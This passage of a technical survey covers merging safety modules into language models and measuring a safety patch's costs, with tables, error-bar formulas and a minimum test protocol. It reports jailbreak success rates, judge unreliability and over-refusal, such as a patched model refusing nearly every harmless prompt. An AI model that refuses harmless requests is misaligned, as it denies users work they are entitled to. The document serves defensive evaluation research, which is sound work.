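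| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 / 70.0 | 39.2 / 70.7 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 / 64.8 | 68.2 / 75.0 |
| Mixed data | 56.6 / 67.4 | 54.7 / 71.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 / 76.0 | 48.6 / 75.0 |
| Spherical merge | 58.2 / 72.6 | 57.8 / 78.0 |
| TIES | 45.2 / 74.9 | 65.1 / 63.6 |
| Drop and rescale, then TIES | 56.1 / 70.0 | 55.9 / 78.5 |

Linear merging kept about a third of the safety model's advantage over the general model. TIES kept 17% of it after supervised fine-tuning but 89% after DPO, where it also gave the worst general performance. The same merging rule can therefore favour safety at one stage of training and general ability at another, so a developer can't choose a rule by its reputation.

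Spherical merging gave the best balance. Its advantage over linear merging may come from the setup, because Aakanksha and colleagues let the proportions of the two models vary from layer to layer for every rule except linear merging. Spherical merging also follows an arc, but that is probably not the reason, since the arc hardly matters for models this close together.

They also varied the safety model's weight in linear merges. As expected, increasing it made the merged model safer but worse at general tasks. They report that a weight of 0.3 was enough to beat mixed data on safety, but this seems inconsistent with the table, where linear merging is less safe than mixed data at both stages.

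Two of their other experiments suggest ways to limit dilution. One is to train further after merging. A spherical merge followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when each model had its DPO training before the merge, though the preference score was four points lower. The other is to put safety data into every module. If every module contains the same safety change s along with its own skill tᵢ, averaging leaves s intact:

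$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s+t_i)=s+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i$$

Aakanksha and colleagues trained six models, each on one language with 15% safety data, and merged them with TIES. The merged model cut harmful answers by up to 6.6 points more than a model trained on all six languages together, and its general performance was up to 3.8 points higher. Merging the models for only three of the languages worked better still. Separately trained modules don't learn identical safety changes, so some interference remains when they are merged.

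Cohere also used merging in a released enterprise model. *Command A* (2025) describes separately trained experts in areas such as code and languages. The developers trained several copies of the multilingual expert with different random seeds and averaged them, which helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference training. Averaging carried little risk of dilution because all the copies had the same purpose, so this is a much easier case than merging one safety module with several unrelated skills.

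### The larger change tends to win

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues merged two safety-related modules. They fully fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, then merged the copies with equal weights. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
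|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading module | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal module | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Drop and rescale, then TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models still refused harmful requests but could no longer grade reliably. They gave fewer correct grades than the 25% expected from random guessing, so they probably often failed to give a grade at all.

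Although the two weight changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, the refusal change still outweighed the other 73.5% of the time where their signs were opposite. The refusal change was four to five times as large in every layer, partly because its module had about 29 times as much training data.

Here the size difference favoured refusal, but it could just as easily work against a small safety adapter. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal module on as little data as the grading module. On its own, the retrained module refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. After a merge using drop and rescale with TIES, the refusal rate fell to 29.2%, almost the same as the original model's, and grading recovered only to 20.0%. Merging by averaging instead gave a refusal rate of 58.8%.

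Size is therefore only part of the explanation. The smaller dataset also made the refusal module weaker, and the drop-and-rescale method depends on a random draw. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the two vectors to equal length before merging, which would be a cleaner test, but they have not tried it.

### Reporting the worst result

An average score can hide the loss of one module. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, measure how much of each module's benefit survives:

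$$\text{retention}=\frac{U(\text{merged})-U(\text{original})}{U(\text{module alone})-U(\text{original})}$$

U is the score on the module's own task. In the averaged Gemma model, retention was 88% for refusal and 16% for grading, so the mean of 52% is far from both.

Tang and colleagues warn that merging safety adapters with skill adapters can dilute safety, and they recommend reporting the lowest retention as well as the average. They also suggest that two adapters can conflict in the model's activations even when their weight changes are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the weight changes would not reveal the conflict. Their results support measuring retention, but because they come from a simulator and small pilot runs, they don't show how much safety real merges lose.

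### Merging with a less safe model

A skill module may itself be unsafe if training for the skill weakened its refusals. Choudhary and colleagues cite *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) as showing that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the merged model.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to prevent this by giving each module its own weights. The method merges an aligned model with specialist models that share its base model, in three steps:

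1. **Location.** For each model, score every weight with the same importance measure as SafePatching. Score the base model in the same way on the same task's data.
2. **Election.** Keep a module's change only where the weight ranks highly in both its own model and the base model.
3. **Disjoint merging.** Discard the changes to any weight that more than one module has selected.

The merged model is

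$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,m_i\odot\tau_i$$

where τᵢ is module i's task vector and the mask mᵢ is 1 for the weights it keeps and 0 elsewhere. In the three-weight example, suppose safety and mathematics both select weight 1, only safety selects weight 2, and only mathematics selects weight 3. With both coefficients at 1, the merged change is (0, 0.4, 0.6). Neither module suffers dilution in its own weight, but both lose the contested one.

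The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, both in per cent. The Llama merges combine an aligned model with a mathematics model and a code model, while the Mistral merge has no code model.

| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 21.5 / 81.1 | 54.8 / 50.2 | 28.3 / 52.2 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.0 / 79.0 | 46.0 / 75.4 | 45.8 / 64.2 |
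| Task arithmetic | 32.0 / 13.1 | 55.8 / 60.9 | 35.0 / 61.6 |
| TIES | 41.3 / 53.0 | 62.0 / 59.2 | 38.3 / 62.9 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 / 52.4 | 16.0 / 50.3 | 4.0 / 46.4 |

LED-Merging gave the safest merge in each family, but with a large loss of mathematical ability. None of these merges solved noticeably more GSM8K problems than the aligned model alone, so the mathematics module gave no clear benefit on this test. The abstract's claim that the method preserves 95% of utility doesn't fit the Llama-3 result, which Ma and colleagues report as 66.3% of the mathematics model's score. Coding ability held up better, with the Llama-3 merge solving 44.6% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 33.6% for the code model alone.

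Most of the trade-off comes from the last step, which discards the contested changes. Without it, the Mistral merge solved 72.9% of GSM8K problems, but 63.0% of attacks succeeded. Adding the step cut successful attacks to 16.0% and lowered the mathematics score by more than 22 points.

The Mistral and Llama-2 merges were also much safer than any of their source models, perhaps because they refuse too much or can no longer give a useful answer. Ma and colleagues recognise the second possibility and leave out the safety scores of rival merges that could no longer follow instructions, but they don't test for over-refusal.

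### What ordinary adapters do to a backbone

Skill modules can also damage abilities that the backbone already has. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public LoRA adapters, none of them a safety module, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adapters covered mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine.

| Merge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
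| Sum at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| Drop and rescale | 62.2% | 45.7% |

Adding all four adapters at full strength lowered the model's score by 10.5 points on GSM8K (calculated from unrounded scores) and by 18.3 points on HumanEval. Halving their strength eliminated nearly all of the GSM8K loss, but the model still lost almost seven points on HumanEval.

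None of the adapters clearly improved GSM8K on its own, and even the mathematics adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points. The GSM8K result was good because weakening these adapters sacrificed no gains on this test. A coefficient of 0.5 would also halve the strength of any safety module in the merge. The best setting for the backbone's skills may not preserve its refusals, so the developer would need to test a separate, larger coefficient for safety.

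### Checking modules before and after the merge

A faulty module, rather than a poor merging rule, can cause much of the damage in a merge. Aharon and colleagues found one adapter that was publicly listed as suitable for Llama-3.1, although its configuration file specified Llama-3 as its base. Adding it to a full-strength merge of the four sound adapters lowered GSM8K accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%.

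A developer should therefore first check where the module came from and which exact base model it was made for. They should read the base version from the configuration file, not the download page, and record a fingerprint of the weights file so that the module they test is the one they merge. Aharon and colleagues searched a public hub for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and only 6 of the 80 they sampled passed their checks. Many of the rest may work well on another version of the base model, so the figure shows how easily a developer can pick the wrong adapter, not how many public adapters are defective.

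The next check is the size of the weight change. For a LoRA adapter with scaling factor γ, the total over all layers ℓ is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_\ell\lVert\gamma\,B_\ell A_\ell\rVert_F^2}$$

Aharon and colleagues rejected adapters with a total size below 1. One supposed code adapter had a size of 0.02 and did practically nothing. A safety adapter with the same fault would leave the model unprotected while its developer believed it was patched. But a deliberately small safety patch might fall below 1 and still work, so the cut-off shouldn't be automatic.

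Comparing adapter sizes can also reveal an imbalance early. Of the four accepted adapters, the mathematics adapter measured 16.6 and the others between 1.1 and 1.7. A safety adapter measuring 1.5 in that merge would risk the same outcome as the grading module in Gemma.

A quick test of behaviour can't replace the version check. On ten short prompts, the adapter made for Llama-3 changed the model's output probabilities no more than some sound adapters did, even though it badly damaged the model's mathematical ability.

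*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that a module can pass safety checks on its own and still make the merged model unsafe. The developer therefore has to run the safety tests, including those for jailbreaks and over-refusal, on the merged model and repeat them whenever a module or coefficient changes.

Someone should also read the merged model's answers. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging can degrade the text even when overall performance appears to improve. If the merged model fails, the developer can leave out the module that causes the conflict or keep it as a separate adapter.

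## How the cost of a patch is measured, and what the tests miss

A claim that a patch does not reduce a model's general ability usually means that its scores on a few standard tests hardly changed. How reliable the claim is depends on what the tests cover, how many questions they contain and who grades the answers.

### What the tests ask

| Test | Measures | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
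| MMLU | Utility | About 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Right letter |
| GSM8K | Utility | 1,319 school mathematics problems | Right final number |
| HumanEval | Utility | 164 short Python tasks | Code passes the supplied checks |
| MT-Bench | Utility | 80 conversations of two turns | A language model's grade from 1 to 10 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, plus 200 unsafe ones | Share of harmless prompts refused |
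| OKTest | Over-refusal | 300 harmless questions with alarming words | Share refused |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | About 80,000 harmless prompts written by language models, with a hard subset of about 1,000 | Share refused |
| StrongREJECT | Safety | About 310 plainly harmful questions | A classifier or a language model as judge |
| HarmBench | Safety | 400 harmful requests in the test set, asked plainly or through jailbreaks | A classifier as judge |

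One of XSTest's harmless prompts is a question about how to build a weapon in Minecraft. A model can comply, refuse, or refuse at first and then answer. Zhao and colleagues had a person classify the responses and counted only full refusals. A patch that added an initial refusal to every answer would therefore leave their refusal rate unchanged.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured 45.9% on GSM8K for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Aharon and colleagues measured 70.7%. The two teams probably used different prompts and different rules for extracting the final number from an answer. Aharon and colleagues also measured only 4.3% on HumanEval for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, far below its published score of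 about 30%, which they attribute to how their software handled the chat format. Most patches lower scores by a few points at most, so their effect can be measured only by comparing scores from the same set-up.

### How large a difference must be

A test contains a small sample of the questions one could ask, so every score includes some luck. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test with n right-or-wrong questions and a score of p:

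$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad\text{for HumanEval at 60\%:}\quad\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{164}}\approx0.038$$

The true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time. When only two published scores are available, the margin for their difference is √2 times as large. The table gives all three figures in percentage points.

| Test | Questions | Assumed score | Standard error | 95% margin, one score | 95% margin, difference |
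|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 60% | 3.8 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 70% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AIME | 30 | 50% | 9.1 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | 8% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

On these figures, chance alone could explain a fall in HumanEval score from 60% to 52% after patching, or a rise in XSTest refusal rate from 8% to 12%.

The developer can do better, because both models answer the same questions. If the patch breaks b problems that the model used to solve and fixes c others, then

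$$\text{difference}=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a patched model fails 15 HumanEval problems that the original solved, and solves 3 that the original failed. Its total falls from 100 to 88 of 164 problems, a drop of 7.3 percentage points. Calculated from the two totals alone, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 18.0 points to a gain of 3.4. The paired formula, which compares the models problem by problem, gives a loss of between 2.4 and 12.3 points, so the drop is statistically significant. Miller recommends publishing such paired results, which require no extra test runs.

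To claim "no loss", a developer needs to show more than a difference too small to detect. They should first decide what loss is acceptable, say two points, and then check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. Suppose that on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, a patched model fails 60 that the original solved and solves 50 that the original failed. The score falls by only 0.8 points, but the interval extends to a loss of 2.3 points, so the result doesn't establish that the loss is under two points.

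One can also work out in advance how many questions a test needs. If a patch changes the outcome on 15% of the questions, detecting a true loss of three points four times out of five takes about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.15}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}300$$

questions, almost exactly the size of GSM8K. HumanEval is far too small for this.

Small reported gains in utility may also be due to chance. SafePatching raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average over seven tests from 40.35 to 40.42. If the patch changed the outcome on 5% of GSM8K problems, chance variation on that test alone would typically move the average by 0.09, more than the reported gain of 0.07. The MT-Bench score rose by 0.13 in the same experiment. If the grades have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error over 80 conversations is about 0.28, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement without a conversation-by-conversation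 comparison.

### Small tests and scores near zero

Sampling several answers to each question reduces a score's standard error, but the number of questions limits the reduction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers to each AIME problem. If the problems' difficulty is spread evenly, Miller's formulas give a standard error of 5.9 points, compared with 9.1 for one answer each. With only 30 problems, more answers could not bring it below 5.3.

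The usual formula also breaks down at the extremes. A model that gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts has a standard error of zero, as if its safety were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results and found that its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. When nothing goes wrong in n tries, its upper end is

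$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}$$

which is 7.1% for 50 prompts and 1.5% for 250. A reported attack success rate of zero on 50 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate of one in fourteen.

Reusing the same questions makes a test look larger than it is. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 harmful questions with each of four jailbreaks, which gives 400 answers. At SafePatching's attack success rate of 7.25%, the standard error is 1.3 points if the answers are independent. If each question tends to succeed or fail under all four jailbreaks, the standard error can reach 2.6 points. Miller's correction for clusters of related answers tripled the standard error on one reading test.

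### Points and percentages

Relative changes exaggerate losses on tests where the model started low. Suppose a patch lowers a code score from 10% to 8%, leaves a knowledge score at 60% and raises a mathematics score from 50% to 53%. The average score rises by 0.3 percentage points, but the relative changes are −20%, 0% and +6%, which average −4.7%. A paper could accurately report these results as either a small improvement or an average relative loss of nearly 5%.

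The code score causes the conflict, because a two-point drop is a fifth of a score of 10 but only a thirtieth of a score of 60. On HumanEval, two points are about three problems. Readers can see this from the scores before and after the patch and the number of questions.

### Damage that the scores hide

Many multiple-choice tests score only the letter a model outputs or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, so a model can lose the ability to write a paragraph without scoring lower. When Zhao and colleagues applied gradient ascent with a KL term to Llama-2-7B-Chat, its average across seven tests, four of them multiple-choice, fell only from 40.35 to 39.02, but its MT-Bench grade fell from 6.01 to 4.01.

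Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more extreme case in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers, and its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. The share of its answers rated harmful on safety tests also rose, from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained this way often answered harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard, the safety classifier, rated many of these letters unsafe. The models had lost the ability to reply properly, which showed up in the scores as a loss of safety.

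They recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside safety, since incoherent text is usually hard to predict. But perplexity can miss a common failure in which the model repeats the same word forever, because that text is very predictable. Someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

A model can score well on safety while refusing harmless requests, a problem that only a test for over-refusal measures directly. In the repeated-patching test of Zhao and colleagues, a model trained with NPO got a perfect safety score but refused almost every harmless XSTest prompt.

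### Plain questions and jailbreaks

A model's safety against plain harmful questions is a poor guide to its safety against disguised ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the undamaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, reversal vectors made the model safer against plain harmful questions but let more jailbreaks succeed. Testing only plain questions would have missed the increase in successful jailbreaks.

Zhao and colleagues drew SafePatching's training data and its main jailbreak test from the same questions. When they tested it on 50 new questions, the attack success rate was 7.50%, almost the same as on the old ones. This is good evidence that the patch hadn't just memorised its training questions.

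Even with plain questions, whether a model appears to have become safer can depend on which set is used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard to grade Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on 500 clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

### When judges disagree

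The simplest judge searches each answer for typical refusal phrases. Several patch studies use it, including those on SafeLoRA and CSULoRA. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared this kind of rule with three language models as judges, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The rule's kappa with the language models was between 0.07 and 0.13, though the models agreed moderately with one another. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate correlation between model judges, and warns against treating any single judge's attack success rate as the true rate.

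*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people, who labeled 6,642 answers to 100 HarmBench requests. The answers came from four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which received the requests either plainly or with jailbreaks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

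The result applies to hard cases. People labelled only answers that another judge, the StrongREJECT classifier, had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many obvious refusals. By the study's counts, people found just 22% of the flagged answers harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which supports the counts.)

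Automated judges do better on a more ordinary mix of answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. These totals don't suggest that GPT-4o's ratings were random, though similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers.

A judge's false alarms matter most when an attack gets many tries. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an attack that produces 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being wrongly counted as successful. Some attacks make that many attempts at a single question, so a patch can appear to fail against an attack that never obtained anything harmful.

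Judges also react to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Many safety patches teach an apologetic refusal, so a judge may give a patch credit for its tone.

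*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges recognise explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer patching a financial assistant should have a specialist check some of the answers.

### Tuning on the test

Most patches have a coefficient, a threshold or a checkpoint to choose, and trying more settings makes a high score by chance more likely. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each scores 60% on HumanEval on average. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about six points too high. The real bias is smaller because the settings solve many of the same problems, but it always makes the chosen setting look better than it is.

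Aharon and colleagues write that many published merging studies tune and test on the same data. Their own study used separate data for each. The best set of coefficients beat plain addition by 8.5 points on the 200 GSM8K problems used for the search and by 6.9 points on the full test. A smaller gain on the full test is expected, though the difference could be chance. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, by contrast, compared settings using the checkpoints that scored best on the test sets.

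The rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter more than the patch. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and applied SafeLoRA to many checkpoints. The most accurate checkpoint with plain LoRA had an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmful-answer rate of 6.9%.

| SafeLoRA checkpoint | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Chosen for safety | 49.7% | 2.5% |

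SafeLoRA lowers accuracy by less than one point under one rule and by almost 19 points under the other. A paper that reported accuracy from the first row and safety from the second would be combining results that no single model achieved.

### Costs outside the usual tests

None of the patch studies cited here tests tool use after a merge, but indirect evidence from ordinary safety fine-tuning is worrying. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, report that such fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's success rate from 64% to 17% on BFCL Multi-Turn, a set of 200 tasks that take several steps with software tools, and from 86% to 65% on API-Bank, where the tool calls are simpler. Both drops are far too large to be chance.

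A model's safety changes over a long session, even without a patch. Sun and colleagues gave seven tool-using models the same 400 harmful requests at different points in a session. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acted safely 5.7% of the time when the harmful request came first, and 57.8% of the time after 20 ordinary tasks. All seven models became safer, by 9 to 52 percentage points. A safety test that opens with the harmful request therefore measures safety only at the start of a session. These studies did not test whether a patch still helps after 20 tasks, or whether it makes the model refuse more ordinary tasks by then.

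Safety patches might also affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* found that alignment training made models overconfident and their answers less varied, and that averaging the weights from before and after alignment recovered much of the calibration. That paper studied alignment as a whole, and none of the patch studies cited here measured calibration for a separate refusal patch.

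The available figures for languages other than English mostly measure safety. In the distillation study, GPT-4o graded about 315 answers per language from a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. It rated 9 English answers and 129 Swahili answers unsafe, and marked another 94 Swahili answers invalid. RESTA's repairs also worked less well in Vietnamese and Chinese than in English. The patch studies cited here don't report over-refusal in any language but English.

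There is little evidence on models above 14 billion parameters. The main example is Han and Takahashi's patch, which made models derived from Qwen3.5-27B lose some general ability and refuse more harmless prompts. The trained refusal adapters and reversal vectors cited here were tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In *Safety Tax*, full safety training badly damaged a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so size alone does not prevent such damage.

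### A minimum test protocol

A developer who adds a patch should do at least the following:

1. Before testing, write down the largest acceptable loss on each utility test and the largest acceptable rise in refusals, in percentage points.
2. Choose the coefficient, threshold and checkpoint on one set of prompts, then run the final test once on another. Neither set should contain the patch's training questions.
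3. Test the model before and after patching with the same prompts, chat format and sampling settings, and save every answer. For a repair, also test the aligned model from before the damage.
4. Measure utility with MMLU, GSM8K, a code test and a test of free writing, and add the model's actual job. HumanEval alone is too small to show that code survived. If the model uses tools or holds long conversations, test those too.
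5. Measure over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest together, which gives 550 harmless prompts, and add OR-Bench's hard subset if possible. Count partial refusals separately.
6. Measure safety with plain harmful questions and at least two kinds of jailbreak, and run the jailbreaks afresh against the patched model. Place some harmful requests late in a conversation, and repeat part of the test in every language that the model serves.
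7. Use two judges of different kinds. Have people read at least 100 answers without knowing which model wrote them, including some that the judges called safe, and count nonsense separately from both refusals and harmful answers.
8. Publish the number of questions, the scores before and after, and how many answers the patch broke and fixed. Give paired 95% intervals in percentage points, and Wilson intervals for rates near zero. All the figures should come from the same checkpoint and coefficient.
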